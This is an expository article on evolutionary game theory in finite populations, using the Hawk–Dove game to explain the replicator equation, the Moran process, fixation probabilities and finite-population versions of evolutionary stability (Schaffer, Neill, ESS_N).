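# Fixation and absorption in finite evolutionary games: why stability depends on population size

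## The replicator equation, the finite population and why absorption is certain

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in the early 1970s with models of animal fights. They treated a game's payoffs as reproductive success. Individuals inherit their strategies rather than choose them, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring who use the same strategy. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, add a cultural reading, in which people copy others who are doing well.

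Theorists model this idea mathematically in two main ways. They can treat the population as infinitely large and follow each strategy's share with a differential equation called the replicator equation. Or they can count individuals and treat births and deaths as random events.

In a game between Hawks, who fight over food, and Doves, who back down, the payoffs can be set so that the replicator equation has its equilibrium at half Hawks and half Doves. Under the equation, a population that starts at 70% Hawks returns to one half and stays there forever. But if the same game is played without mutation in a finite population, even one of a billion, the population ends up all Hawk or all Dove with probability 1. Biologists call this outcome fixation of the surviving strategy, and probabilists call it absorption. Both results are theorems despite the apparent contradiction, so "stable" must mean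 something different in the finite case.

### The Hawk–Dove game

A game with two strategies, A and B, has four payoffs. A earns a against another A and b against B; B earns c against A and d against another B.

In the Hawk–Dove game two individuals contest a prize, here worth 2. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026) derives the payoffs in the usual way. Two Hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury, which here costs 4, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A Hawk who meets a Dove takes the whole prize, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves settle the matter without injury and each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 1. Suppose also that every individual has a baseline fitness of 2 from the rest of its life. Adding that to each payoff gives the version of the game that serves as the example from here on:

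| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk (A) earns | a = 1 | b = 4 |
| Dove (B) earns | c = 2 | d = 3 |

Against a Hawk it is better to be a Dove (2 beats 1), and against a Dove it is better to be a Hawk (4 beats 3). Each strategy therefore does better when it is rare.

### The replicator equation and its three outcomes

Let x be the share of the population that plays A. If individuals meet at random, the average payoffs are

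f_A = ax + b(1 − x) and f_B = cx + d(1 − x).

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, got from here to an equation of motion with one assumption, that the number of individuals using a strategy grows exponentially at a rate equal to its payoff. A strategy's share is its number divided by the total, and differentiating that fraction shows that the share grows at the strategy's own payoff minus the population average. With two strategies the average is x·f_A + (1 − x)·f_B, so A's advantage over the average is (1 − x)(f_A − f_B), and the replicator equation becomes

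dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everyone plays the same strategy. Without mutation, a missing strategy has nobody to reproduce it. Everything else depends on the sign of f_A − f_B = (a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x). This is a straight line in x, so it crosses zero at most once, which leaves only three outcomes apart from ties:

| Payoffs | Outcome from a mixed start |
|---|---|
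| a > c and b > d (or both reversed) | Dominance: the better strategy takes over |
| a < c and b > d | Coexistence: the share of A moves to x* |
| a > c and b < d | Two stable pure states: A takes over from above x*, B from below |

Here x* is the mixed equilibrium, the share of A at which both strategies earn the same:

x* = (b − d)/(b − d + c − a).

If a = c and b = d, both strategies always earn the same payoff, so their shares never change under the replicator equation. Traulsen and Hauert note that this neutral case is of little interest there but becomes an important reference point in finite populations.

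Hawk–Dove is a coexistence game. Its payoffs give x* = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and its equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). At 70% Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.9 on average and a Dove 2.3, so the share of Hawks falls. At 30% Hawks, a Hawk earns 3.1 and a Dove 2.7, so the share rises. In the original contest, x* is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury. If that loss is much larger than the value of the prize, nearly everyone at equilibrium is a Dove, which is one possible explanation of why so many animal contests end without serious violence.

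The calculus assumes that the shares are smooth functions of time. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that this is possible only if the population is infinitely large, or if x stands for an expected value over many populations. These readings differ because an average Hawk share of one half across many populations is compatible with half of them being all Hawk and the other half all Dove.

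### Stability in an infinite population

The literature uses three notions of equilibrium, and they answer different questions.

A strategy is a *Nash equilibrium* (strictly, a symmetric one) if it is a best reply to itself, meaning that nobody can earn more by using another strategy when everyone else uses it. Neither Hawk nor Dove is a Nash equilibrium, but "play Hawk with probability 1/2" is, because Hawk, Dove and any mixture of them all earn 2.5 against it.

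Hofbauer and Sigmund call a population state *asymptotically stable* under an equation of motion if any population that starts close enough to the state stays close to it and converges to it over time. In Hawk–Dove, the state x* = 1/2 is asymptotically stable. The states x = 0 and x = 1 are also rest points, but they are not asymptotically stable. For example, a few Doves among Hawks earn 2 while the Hawks earn 1, so the Doves multiply.

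An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, is one that resists every sufficiently rare mutant once the whole population uses it. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave the test. Write E(p, q) for the expected payoff of strategy p against strategy q. Then s is an ESS if, for every other strategy m, either

- E(s, s) > E(m, s), or
- E(s, s) = E(m, s) and E(s, m) > E(m, m).

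While mutants are rare, nearly every opponent is a resident, so payoffs against residents determine whether the mutants spread. Payoffs against mutants matter only if those against residents are equal. In Hawk–Dove, every strategy earns 2.5 against the half-and-half strategy, so the payoffs are always equal when it is the resident. Against a mutant who plays Hawk with probability m, the half-and-half strategy earns more than the mutant by 2(1/2 − m)², which is positive unless m = 1/2. The half-and-half strategy is therefore an ESS, and it is the only one in this game.

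Every ESS corresponds to an asymptotically stable state of the replicator equation. Taylor and Jonker observe that the converse also holds with two strategies, but it can fail with three. They constructed a three-strategy game whose mixed equilibrium is dynamically stable but fails Maynard Smith's test for an ESS, because a small group with 18 players of strategy 1 for every 17 of strategy 2 earns more on average than the residents. The group cannot use this advantage, however, because its strategy-2 members earn much more than its strategy-1 members. Its composition therefore shifts, and the population spirals back to equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker argue that the group could win only by sharing its reproductive success internally to hold the 18:17 ratio.

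### A mixture of specialists or a population of mixers

A population can play Hawk half the time in two ways. In a *polymorphic* population, half the individuals always play Hawk and the other half always play Dove. In a population of *mixed strategists*, every individual plays Hawk with probability 1/2 in each contest. Maynard Smith allowed for both when he defined the ESS, and an observer who only counted fights could not tell them apart.

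The replicator equation for Hawk and Dove describes the polymorphic population. Taylor and Jonker state the assumption that each individual uses the same pure strategy throughout its life and passes it on to its offspring. The equation therefore tracks the numbers of two types, individuals that always play Hawk and individuals that always play Dove. Hofbauer and Sigmund show how to include individuals that play mixed strategies by treating each mixed strategy as a further type with its own share, but x must then measure the share of a type of individual rather than the frequency of an action.

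In an infinite population with two pure strategies, the distinction between a mixed ESS and a stable polymorphism matters little, because both predict the same frequency of fighting. It matters much more in a finite population, because chance can eliminate the last Hawk from a mixture of specialists, whereas Hawk play persists if every individual is a mixer that plays both roles. The analysis below is about specialists unless mixers are mentioned.

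### The Moran process

A model of a finite population needs a rule for births and deaths. The most common choice in this literature is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. In its original form, fitness did not depend on how common each type was (*Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, 2008). Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues analysed a version in which fitness comes from a game (*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, 2004).

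Let N be the number of individuals, which never changes, and i the number who play A. Each individual's fitness is its average payoff against the other N − 1:

f_i = (a(i − 1) + b(N − i))/(N − 1) for an A-player,

g_i = (ci + d(N − i − 1))/(N − 1) for a B-player.

The terms i − 1 and N − i − 1 appear because nobody plays against itself. (This looks like bookkeeping, but in small populations it can change which strategy has the advantage.)

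At each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness. Its offspring uses the same strategy and replaces an individual drawn uniformly at random, possibly the parent. The number of A-players goes up by one if an A-player reproduces and a B-player dies, and down by one in the opposite case. Writing F = i·f_i + (N − i)·g_i for the population's total fitness, the transition probabilities are

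P(i → i + 1) = (i·f_i / F) × (N − i)/N,

P(i → i − 1) = ((N − i)·g_i / F) × i/N,

and otherwise i stays where it is. For Hawk–Dove in a population of ten they come to:

| Hawks out of 10 | Chance of one more Hawk | Chance of one fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 0.261 | 0.239 |
| 9 | 0.086 | 0.129 |

The population tends to move towards the middle, since a lone Hawk or a lone Dove is more likely to multiply than to die out. But with nine Hawks and one Dove, the Dove still has about a one in twelve chance of disappearing on the next step.

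These formulas also explain the baseline fitness of 2. Two Hawks earn −1 from their contest, and a negative number cannot serve as a weight in a lottery for reproduction. The baseline cancels from f_A − f_B, so it has no effect in the replicator equation, but it does affect the Moran process, where the probabilities depend on the ratio of the two fitnesses. With a baseline of 100, Hawks and Doves would reproduce at almost the same rate and chance would play a much larger part. According to *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, the Moran process corresponds in large populations to an "adjusted" replicator equation, which divides the growth rate by the average payoff. With two strategies and positive payoffs, this changes the speed of the motion but not its direction.

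### Why absorption is certain

The Moran process is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, here the number i. A state is *absorbing* if the chain can never leave it. Without mutation, the states i = 0 and i = N are absorbing because a population of one type can only produce more of that type.

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the example of a drunkard on a street with five corners, with home at one end and a bar at the other. At each of the three corners in between, he walks left or right with equal probability, and he stops for good at either end. Starting from the middle, he takes four steps on average to reach an end. He unsurprisingly stops eventually, since nothing pulls him back to the middle. Absorption is less obvious in Hawk–Dove, where selection pulls the population back towards a mix of the two strategies. The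 general proof on the LibreTexts page covers both cases, and for the Moran process it takes only a few lines.

1. Suppose both strategies are present, so i lies between 1 and N − 1. All fitnesses are positive, so P(i → i − 1) is positive too. The chain can therefore step straight down from i to 0 in at most N − 1 steps, and the probability of that path, a product of positive numbers, is positive.
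2. There are only N − 1 mixed states. So there is a smallest such probability, q, and it is greater than zero.
3. From any mixed state, then, the chance of still being mixed N − 1 steps later is at most 1 − q. After k stretches of that length it is at most (1 − q)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

The population is therefore absorbed with probability 1. For ten individuals, five of them Hawks, the direct path to all-Dove has a probability of only about 0.00014, but there is no limit on the number of chances for it to occur.

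The argument does not depend on x* or on which game is being played. It depends on two features of the updating rule, and the conclusion can fail if either is removed. The first is that a lost strategy never returns. Traulsen and Hauert contrast the Moran process with "innovative" rules, such as switching to the best reply to the current population even if nobody is using it. Under such a rule, a population with only one strategy can gain another, so the pure states may not be absorbing.

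For absorption to be certain, a strategy must also sometimes spread even when it earns less. Traulsen and Hauert describe a process in which an individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly selected role model and may copy the role model's strategy. In the limit of strong selection, the individual copies a role model who earns more, never copies one who earns less, and copies one who earns the same with probability one half. In a Hawk–Dove game with ten players, Hawks earn more when there are five or fewer of them, Doves earn more when there are seven or more Hawks, and the two tie at six. Under strong selection, once the number of Hawks is between five and seven, it stays in that range forever. The mixture is certain to be lost if the population is finite and can also move against selection, but finiteness alone isn't enough. Any fitness-weighted lottery, such as Moran's, allows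 such moves.

### What replaces the question "is it stable?"

A mixed finite population therefore cannot be asymptotically stable. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2011) describes this in Markov chain terms: every state is transient except the two pure ones. In Hawk–Dove, this nearly reverses the result from the replicator equation. The equation's only stable state is mixed, so a finite population must eventually leave it and end in one of the two pure states, which are unstable under the equation.

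The two models can still agree for a very long time. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, describe a first phase in which the population moves towards the stable mixture, much as the replicator equation predicts, and a later one in which chance carries it to one of the ends. The proof above gives no useful estimate of when the later phase begins. Traulsen and Hauert report that in coexistence games the average time to absorption grows exponentially with population size, so a large population may keep its mixture for longer than any biologically relevant timescale.

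The yes-or-no question of whether a strategy is stable must therefore be replaced by several narrower ones. When one mutant appears in a population of the other type, does it have the higher fitness, so that selection helps it to invade? How likely are its descendants to take over? If both strategies are present, how long does the mixture last, and what proportions of Hawks and Doves are likely in the meantime? If mutation keeps reintroducing strategies that have died out, so that no state is final, which states does the population spend its time in? The answers depend on N as well as on the four payoffs, and a strategy may be stable by one of these criteria but not by another.

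## How population size changes payoffs and invasion

Population size affects a game even without chance, because individuals don't play against themselves. In a population of six Hawks and four Doves, each Hawk meets five Hawks and four Doves, while each Dove meets six Hawks and three Doves, so Doves face tougher opposition. Hawks and Doves each earn a total of 21 over nine contests. The replicator equation leaves out this difference in opponents. At 60% Hawks, it gives a Hawk 2.2 per contest and a Dove 2.4, so it predicts that the share of Hawks will fall.

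### The correction to the payoff difference

The average payoffs in the Moran process share the divisor N − 1, which has no bearing on which strategy is ahead. Without it, A's lead in total payoff over all N − 1 encounters is

h_i = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] − [ci + d(N − i − 1)].

Collecting terms gives

h_i = (a − c)i + (b − d)(N − i) − (a − d).

Dividing by N and writing x for i/N makes the comparison with the infinite population plain:

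h_i/N = (a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x) − (a − d)/N.

The first two terms are the payoff difference in the replicator equation, and the last is a correction of order 1/N. Because individuals don't play against themselves, an A-player misses one encounter with payoff a and a B-player misses one with payoff d, so the correction hurts whichever strategy does better against its own kind. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, checked this explanation by letting individuals play against themselves, which removes the correction at every population size.

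The number of A-players at which both strategies earn the same is

i = Nx* + (d − a)/(b − d + c − a).

The point where payoffs are equal differs from Nx* by the same number of individuals at every population size. In Hawk–Dove, h_i = N − 2i + 2, so payoffs are equal at N/2 + 1 Hawks, which is 6 of 10, 51 of 100 or 501 of 1,000.

The shift can also be larger and in the opposite direction. Antal and colleagues use a game with a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1, where x* is 2/3 but the finite balance point is three A-players below Nx*. In a population split equally between the two strategies, B earns more when N is below 18 and A earns more when it is above 18.

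### Spite

The same lead can be sorted by opponent. Pick one A-player and one B-player. They have N − 2 opponents in common, of whom i − 1 play A and N − i − 1 play B, and they also meet each other. So

h_i = (i − 1)(a − c) + (N − i − 1)(b − d) + (b − c).

The terms for shared opponents grow with the population, but the term for the direct encounter, b − c, stays the same. When N = 2, there are no shared opponents, so only b − c remains. The payoffs a and d drop out because neither player can meet another of its own type.

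In a Hawk–Dove population of two, the Hawk earns 4 and the Dove earns 2. The Dove can't earn more against a Hawk, because fighting back would lower its payoff to 1. But fighting back would also lower the Hawk's payoff to 1, eliminating the Hawk's advantage. This is an example of spite, in which an individual improves its relative position by lowering others' payoffs, even if its own payoff also falls. Spite can succeed because reproduction in a population of fixed size depends on how an individual's payoff compares with everyone else's.

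In a larger population, an individual's switch from Dove to Hawk lowers each rival's average payoff by less. Suppose a lone Dove among N − 1 Hawks becomes a Hawk. It gets 1 less in every encounter, so its average payoff falls by 1. Each of the others gets 3 less, but in only one of its N − 1 encounters, so its average falls by 3/(N − 1). The switch improves the individual's relative position if N is less than 4, leaves it unchanged at N = 4, and worsens it in any larger population.

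Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that this kind of spite is a general feature of evolutionary stability in finite populations and becomes stronger as the population shrinks. Schaffer applied the idea to firms with market power in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* A firm that gives up some profit reduces its own chance of survival, but it may reduce the chances of its profit-maximising competitors by more. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes a similar case in repeated games, where extortioners by definition outperform their direct co-player. In a population of two, that advantage is enough for extortion to spread, and an extortionate strategy can remain stable up to some critical population size.

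Taylor and colleagues isolate the effect of population size in a game where everyone earns 3 from meeting an A-player and 1 from meeting a B-player, whatever they play themselves. Players can't change their own payoff by switching, so the strategies are neutral under the replicator equation. In a finite population of N players, however, B-players earn 2/(N − 1) more on average than A-players in every mixture, because an A-player benefits everyone except itself.

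Raising the benefit from 3 to 5 doubles B's advantage. This may help explain why increasing the benefits of prosocial behaviour can make spiteful individuals fitter relative to prosocial ones, a puzzle that *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) takes from work by Forber and Smead. In this simple game, B's advantage grows because the larger benefit goes to the giver's rivals.

The size of the interacting group also matters. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, study a game in which groups of n individuals contribute to a shared good. Each contributor bears its own cost, while all n members receive the benefit. In an infinite population, a contribution is a candidate for stability if a slight increase would raise the contributor's benefit and cost equally. In a finite population of N individuals,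 the extra benefit is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), because the other n − 1 group members, who are also competitors, receive it too. This factor is about 0.98 for groups of 5 in a population of 200. If the whole population forms one group, the factor is zero and the smallest contributors always have the highest fitness.

### When the same payoffs make a different game

Because h_i is a straight line in i, its signs at the two ends determine which of the replicator equation's three outcomes the finite game resembles. One end is a single A-player among B-players, and the other is a single B-player among A-players:

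h_1 = (b − c) + (N − 2)(b − d),

h_(N−1) = (b − c) + (N − 2)(a − c).

In Taylor and colleagues' tests of invasion, selection favours A invading B if h_1 is positive, and B invading A if h_(N−1) is negative. If each strategy can invade the other, it is a coexistence game. If neither can, both pure states resist invasion. If only one can, it earns more in every mixture and is dominant.

Their example with a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1 passes through three of these types as N changes. A dominates in an infinite population because it earns more than B against either opponent, by 0.1 against A and 0.02 against B. But when an A-player meets a B-player, A earns 1.02 and B earns 3, a difference of 1.98. A can make up this difference only against the N − 2 other players that both of them face. If those players are all A-players, A gains 0.1 on B per opponent, so a single B mutant earns more than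 the A-players until the population reaches 22. If they are all B-players, A gains only 0.02 per opponent, so a single A mutant earns more than the B-players only once the population reaches 102.

The table compares this with two more of their examples and Hawk–Dove. It leaves out population sizes 101, 11 and 4, where one of the invasion tests is an exact tie.

| a, b; c, d | Small populations | Intermediate | Large populations |
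|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 1.02; 3, 1 | B dominant, up to 21 | Both pure states resist invasion, 22 to 100 | A dominant, from 102 |
| 2.07, 1.07; 2, 1 | B dominant, up to 15 | none | A dominant, from 16 |
| 1.9, 1.1; 2, 1 | B dominant, up to 10 | none | Coexistence, from 12 |
| 1, 4; 2, 3 (Hawk–Dove) | Hawk dominant, up to 3 | none | Coexistence, from 5 |

Taylor and colleagues also give simpler approximate thresholds, (a − d)/(a − c) and (a − d)/(b − d), which equal 21 and 105 in the first example. These are the population sizes at which the line h_i equals zero at i = N and i = 0, respectively, rather than at the states with one mutant.

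There is no general population size above which the correction stops mattering. The last two games in the table both have x* = 1/2, but the one with payoff differences of 0.1 needs more than twice as many individuals before its strategies can coexist. If the differences against shared opponents were a hundred times smaller still, the threshold would be around a hundred times higher. In some games, though, population size doesn't affect which strategy earns more. If a > c, b > d and b > c, every term in A's lead is positive or zero, so A dominates at every N.

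### An ESS that mutants can invade

These thresholds concern individuals who always play the same pure strategy. The correction also affects populations of mixed strategists, where it can matter at every population size. Riley showed in 1979 that a strategy can satisfy Maynard Smith's definition of an ESS and still be open to invasion in a finite population. In *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, Neill (2004) traces both this result and a later one by Vickery, which Maynard Smith disputed, to the fact that a mutant cannot meet itself.

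In Hawk–Dove, for example, suppose all residents play Hawk with probability 1/2, the game's only ESS in an infinite population, and a single mutant always plays Hawk. The mutant meets only residents and earns 2.5 per encounter. A resident earns 2.5 against each of the other N − 2 residents but only 1.5 against the mutant, so the mutant's average is higher by 1/(N − 1). This advantage shrinks as the population grows but is positive at every finite size. Any mutant who plays Hawk more than half the time also has an advantage.

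Maynard Smith's test misses the mutant's advantage because it treats the two types' payoffs against residents as equal, and then compares their payoffs against mutants. But when there is only one mutant, only residents can meet it, and meeting it lowers their payoff.

### Schaffer's finite-population ESS

Schaffer therefore rebuilt the definition around relative payoff, with an equilibrium condition and a stability condition. Let s be the resident strategy and m the mutant one, with E(s, m) again meaning the payoff of s against m. The equilibrium condition concerns one mutant among N − 1 residents. The mutant must not earn more than they do:

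(N − 1)E(m, s) ≤ (N − 2)E(s, s) + E(s, m).

The Nash equilibrium condition compares the mutant's payoff with what it would have earned by playing s. Schaffer's condition instead compares the mutant's payoff with what the residents earn while the mutant is present. A deviation that lowers the mutant's payoff can therefore succeed if it lowers the residents' payoffs more.

The stability condition covers two or more mutants of the same type, and requires the residents to earn more than the mutants. If there are k mutants, a mutant has k − 1 others of its kind to meet and a resident has k. The average payoffs are then

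mutant: [(N − k)E(m, s) + (k − 1)E(m, m)]/(N − 1),

resident: [(N − k − 1)E(s, s) + kE(s, m)]/(N − 1).

For Hawk–Dove these conditions can be solved exactly. If residents play Hawk with probability p and a single mutant does so with probability m, the mutant's lead in total payoff is

(m − p)[N − 2p(N − 2)].

For N above 4, the bracket is zero when p = 1/2 + 1/(N − 2), and then no lone mutant can do better than the residents. A group of k mutants falls behind by 2(k − 1)(m − p)² in total, so the strategy also passes the stability test against any number of mutants of one type. This agrees with Schaffer's result that, in a game with two pure strategies, a mixed ESS is globally stable against any one type of mutant. He treats simultaneous invasion by two types separately.

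The stable probability of playing Hawk is 0.625 in a population of ten and about 0.501 in a population of 1,000. In populations of four or fewer, the ESS is always to play Hawk. The probability of 0.625 is consistent with the balance point of six Hawks in ten, because a Hawk and a Dove in that population share eight opponents, five of whom are Hawks, and 5/8 is 0.625.

### Neill's large-population ESS

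Schaffer's conditions require a known N. Biologists often know only that a population is large, and they usually treat it as infinite, assuming the correction for finite size is negligible. Neill shows that this assumption can be wrong and proposes a definition for populations that are finite, large and of unknown size. A strategy s is a *large-population ESS* if, for any alternative m and any fixed number k, residents earn more than mutants in every sufficiently large population with between 1 and k mutants.

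The test follows from subtracting the two averages above. Multiplied by N − 1, the residents' lead is

(N − k − 1)[E(s, s) − E(m, s)] + (k − 1)[E(s, m) − E(m, m)] + [E(s, m) − E(m, s)].

Only the first term grows with N, so in a large population it settles the matter unless it is zero. If it is zero, the rest must be positive for k = 1 and for every larger k. That gives Neill's two criteria, which must hold for every alternative m:

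1. E(m, s) ≤ E(s, s).
2. If these are equal, then E(s, m) ≥ E(m, m) and E(s, m) > E(m, s).

Maynard Smith's tie-break asks only for E(s, m) > E(m, m). Neill adds the comparison from the direct encounter and relaxes the other inequality.

His main example has these payoffs:

| | against resident | against mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Resident earns | 2 | 0 |
| Mutant earns | 2 | −1 |

The resident strategy is an ESS by Maynard Smith's test, since both types earn the same against residents, while against mutants a resident earns 0 and a mutant earns −1. In the formula for the residents' lead, the first term is zero, the second is k − 1 and the third is −2, so the lead is k − 3. One or two mutants earn more than the residents, three earn the same, and four or more earn less. The lead doesn't depend on N, so the break-even number is three whether the population is a hundred or a billion.

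As N grows, three mutants' share of the population approaches zero, so in the infinite-population model they are equivalent to none. Neill argues that they can still matter if another mutant type arrives. He adds a second mutant strategy with the same payoffs as the first, except that the two earn 1,000 when they meet each other. A few survivors of the first invasion could then allow the second to succeed, and a mixture of the two mutant types would replace the residents.

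A strategy can also be a large-population ESS but fail Maynard Smith's test for an ESS. In the game where everyone earns 3 from an A-player and 1 from a B-player, B is an example because A and B earn the same payoff against each opponent in that test.

Hawk–Dove has no large-population ESS. Playing Hawk half the time fails the second criterion against mutants that play Hawk more often, and every other strategy fails the first. Schaffer's definition still gives a stable strategy at each N, and its probability of playing Hawk approaches one half as N grows. Neill accepts that treating a large population as infinite makes sense in such a case. His definition is stricter because it requires a single strategy to be stable at all sufficiently large population sizes.

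Rivasplata, Rychtár and Sykes, in *Evolutionary Games in Finite Populations*, dispute how serious a problem the surviving mutants are for Maynard Smith's definition. In their model, payoffs add offspring and the population grows. They simulate a game with a break-even point of ten mutants, starting with one mutant among twenty residents. The mutants roughly double in each period, but after four periods their share of the population begins to fall. They prove that if residents have a positive payoff against each other, an ESS in Maynard Smith's sense keeps the mutants' share small in a large enough initial population, and that this share eventually tends to zero. They do not count such mutants as successful invaders. This doesn't refute Neill's calculation, because mutants in a population of constant size cannot grow past the break-even point in this way.

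### Random drift

Schaffer and Neill both ignore random drift, the change in numbers due to chance births and deaths. They assume that the type with the higher payoff increases and the other decreases. Neill acknowledges that drift might eventually eliminate a few surviving mutants, but assumes that it is negligible compared with selection.

That assumption is hard to defend in his own example. With N = 1,000, a lone mutant earns 2 and a resident earns about 1.998. If these payoffs are the fitnesses in a Moran process, the next change in the number of mutants is an increase with probability 0.50025. The mutant's chance of surviving that change is therefore close to one half, and it gets closer in larger populations, because the mutant's advantage shrinks as N grows while the number of mutants remains around three.

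Drift matters even where selection is strong. A single Hawk among nine Doves earns 4, while each Dove earns about 2.9, so the Hawk easily passes the invasion test. It still has a 42% chance of dying before it leaves a surviving offspring. Payoff comparisons alone therefore don't give the probability that a favoured mutant establishes itself, or that a disfavoured one takes over.

Molina and Earn prove that for any finite population size N, however large, there are games in which selection opposes the invasion of mutants very similar to the residents, yet makes them more likely to take over than a mutant with no effect on fitness. These mutants do worse than the residents while they are rare, but selection begins to favour them if they become common enough by chance.

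## Fixation probability and the two-part test of stability

Whether a mutant's descendants take over depends on every step, from the first onward. The mutant's early advantage or disadvantage can shrink or reverse as the mixture changes. The fixation probability combines all these steps into one number, which can be calculated exactly for the Moran process with a known formula.

### The formula

Let φ_i be the probability that A eventually takes over when i individuals play A, so φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. In the Moran process, the number of A-players changes by at most one at a time (probabilists call this a birth–death chain). One step later there are i + 1, i − 1 or still i A-players, and φ_i is the average of the takeover probabilities from those three states:

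φ_i = P(i → i + 1)φ_(i+1) + P(i → i − 1)φ_(i−1) + [1 − P(i → i + 1) − P(i → i − 1)]φ_i.

Cancelling φ_i and collecting terms gives

P(i → i + 1)[φ_(i+1) − φ_i] = P(i → i − 1)[φ_i − φ_(i−1)].

The two transition probabilities have all their factors in common except the fitness of the type that reproduces. Their ratio is therefore g_i/f_i, and

φ_(i+1) − φ_i = (g_i/f_i)[φ_i − φ_(i−1)].

So each extra A-player raises A's chance of taking over by g_i/f_i times as much as the one before. The first raises it from 0 to φ_1, which is the fixation probability of a single A mutant, ρ_A. All N increases must add up to 1, so

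ρ_A = 1/(1 + q_1 + q_2 + … + q_(N−1)), where q_k = (g_1/f_1)(g_2/f_2)…(g_k/f_k).

The last increase, from φ_(N−1) to 1, is the chance that A fails to take over when only one B-player is left. Since one type must win, this is ρ_B, the fixation probability of a single B mutant. It equals ρ_A times all the ratios, which gives

ρ_A/ρ_B = (f_1/g_1)(f_2/g_2)…(f_(N−1)/g_(N−1)).

In a Hawk–Dove population of four, the steps are:

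| Hawks | Hawk fitness f_i | Dove fitness g_i | g_i/f_i | q_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7/3 | 7/9 | 14/27 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14/27 |

The three values of q add up to 46/27. A lone Hawk therefore takes over with probability 27/73, or 0.370, and a lone Dove with probability 14/73, or 0.192.

### The neutral benchmark

If both types always have the same fitness, every ratio is 1 and the formula gives ρ = 1/N. The same answer follows without algebra. Without mutation, everyone alive in the distant future will descend from one member of today's population, and if nobody has an advantage, each of the N members is equally likely to be that ancestor.

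Taylor and colleagues define selection as favouring A replacing B if ρ_A is greater than 1/N, and as opposing it if ρ_A is less than 1/N. In the population of four, where 1/N is 0.25, selection favours Hawk replacing Dove and opposes Dove replacing Hawk.

A mutant can be well above this line and still usually fail. Suppose a mutant's fitness is r times that of the residents in every mixture. The formula then becomes a geometric series, with the sum

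ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N).

With a 10% advantage in a population of 100, the mutant takes over about 9% of the time. This is about nine times the neutral rate, but the mutation still usually disappears.

The bar is this low because a large population produces more mutants. If each birth produces a mutant with a small probability u, N births produce about Nu mutants, and Nuρ of these take over. For neutral mutants, this number is u at any population size. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, therefore treat Nρ as the rate of evolution relative to that of neutral mutants. A strategy with Nρ = 2 replaces its rival twice as often as a neutral mutant would.

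Hawk–Dove passes through three regimes as the population grows:

| N | Lone Hawk takes over | Lone Dove takes over | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.370 | 0.192 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.268 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.239 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.187 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.043 | 0.350 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.465 | 0.010 |

Up to N = 6, only Hawk beats the benchmark. From N = 7 to N = 71, both strategies beat it, and from N = 72 only Dove does. Within the middle range, a lone Hawk is more likely to take over than a lone Dove up to N = 15, and less likely from N = 16.

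Hawk leads in small populations because the direct encounter between the two types matters most there. Dove leads in larger ones because it faces a smaller fitness disadvantage when eliminating the last few opponents. When only a few Doves remain, a Dove's fitness is about twice a Hawk's, and Hawks must increase despite this. When only a few Hawks remain, a Hawk's fitness is only about 4/3 of a Dove's. The payoff *difference* is 1 in both cases, which is why the replicator equation has its equilibrium at exactly half Hawks and half Doves, but reproduction in the Moran process depends on fitness ratios.

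### ESS_N

Because selection can favour the takeover of a mutant that it opposes while rare, Nowak and colleagues proposed a definition of evolutionary stability with two conditions. Strategy B is an *ESS_N*, meaning evolutionarily stable in a population of size N, if

1. a single A mutant has lower fitness than the B residents, and
2. ρ_A is less than 1/N.

If there are more than two strategies, B must pass both conditions against each of the others.

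For N = 2, both conditions reduce to b < c. Hawk is an ESS_N in populations of two and three, but not in populations of four or more, where a lone Dove is at least as fit as the Hawks. Dove is not an ESS_N at any population size, because a lone Hawk is always fitter than the Doves.

In other games, the stable strategy changes with population size. Nowak and colleagues give an example in which both strategies, A and B, are evolutionarily stable in the infinite-population sense. For N up to 12, only B is an ESS_N; for N from 13 to 52, both are; and for N of 53 or more, only A is. In a second example, B dominates A in an infinite population, but A is the only ESS_N for N up to 17.

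### The eight selection scenarios

For each strategy, selection either favours or opposes invasion by a single mutant, and either favours or opposes replacement relative to 1/N. With two strategies, that makes sixteen combinations. Taylor and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, only eight can occur:

| Which mutants can invade? | Which replacements does selection favour? |
|---|---|
| only A | only A replacing B |
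| only B | only B replacing A |
| both | only A replacing B, only B replacing A, or both |
| neither | only A replacing B, only B replacing A, or neither |

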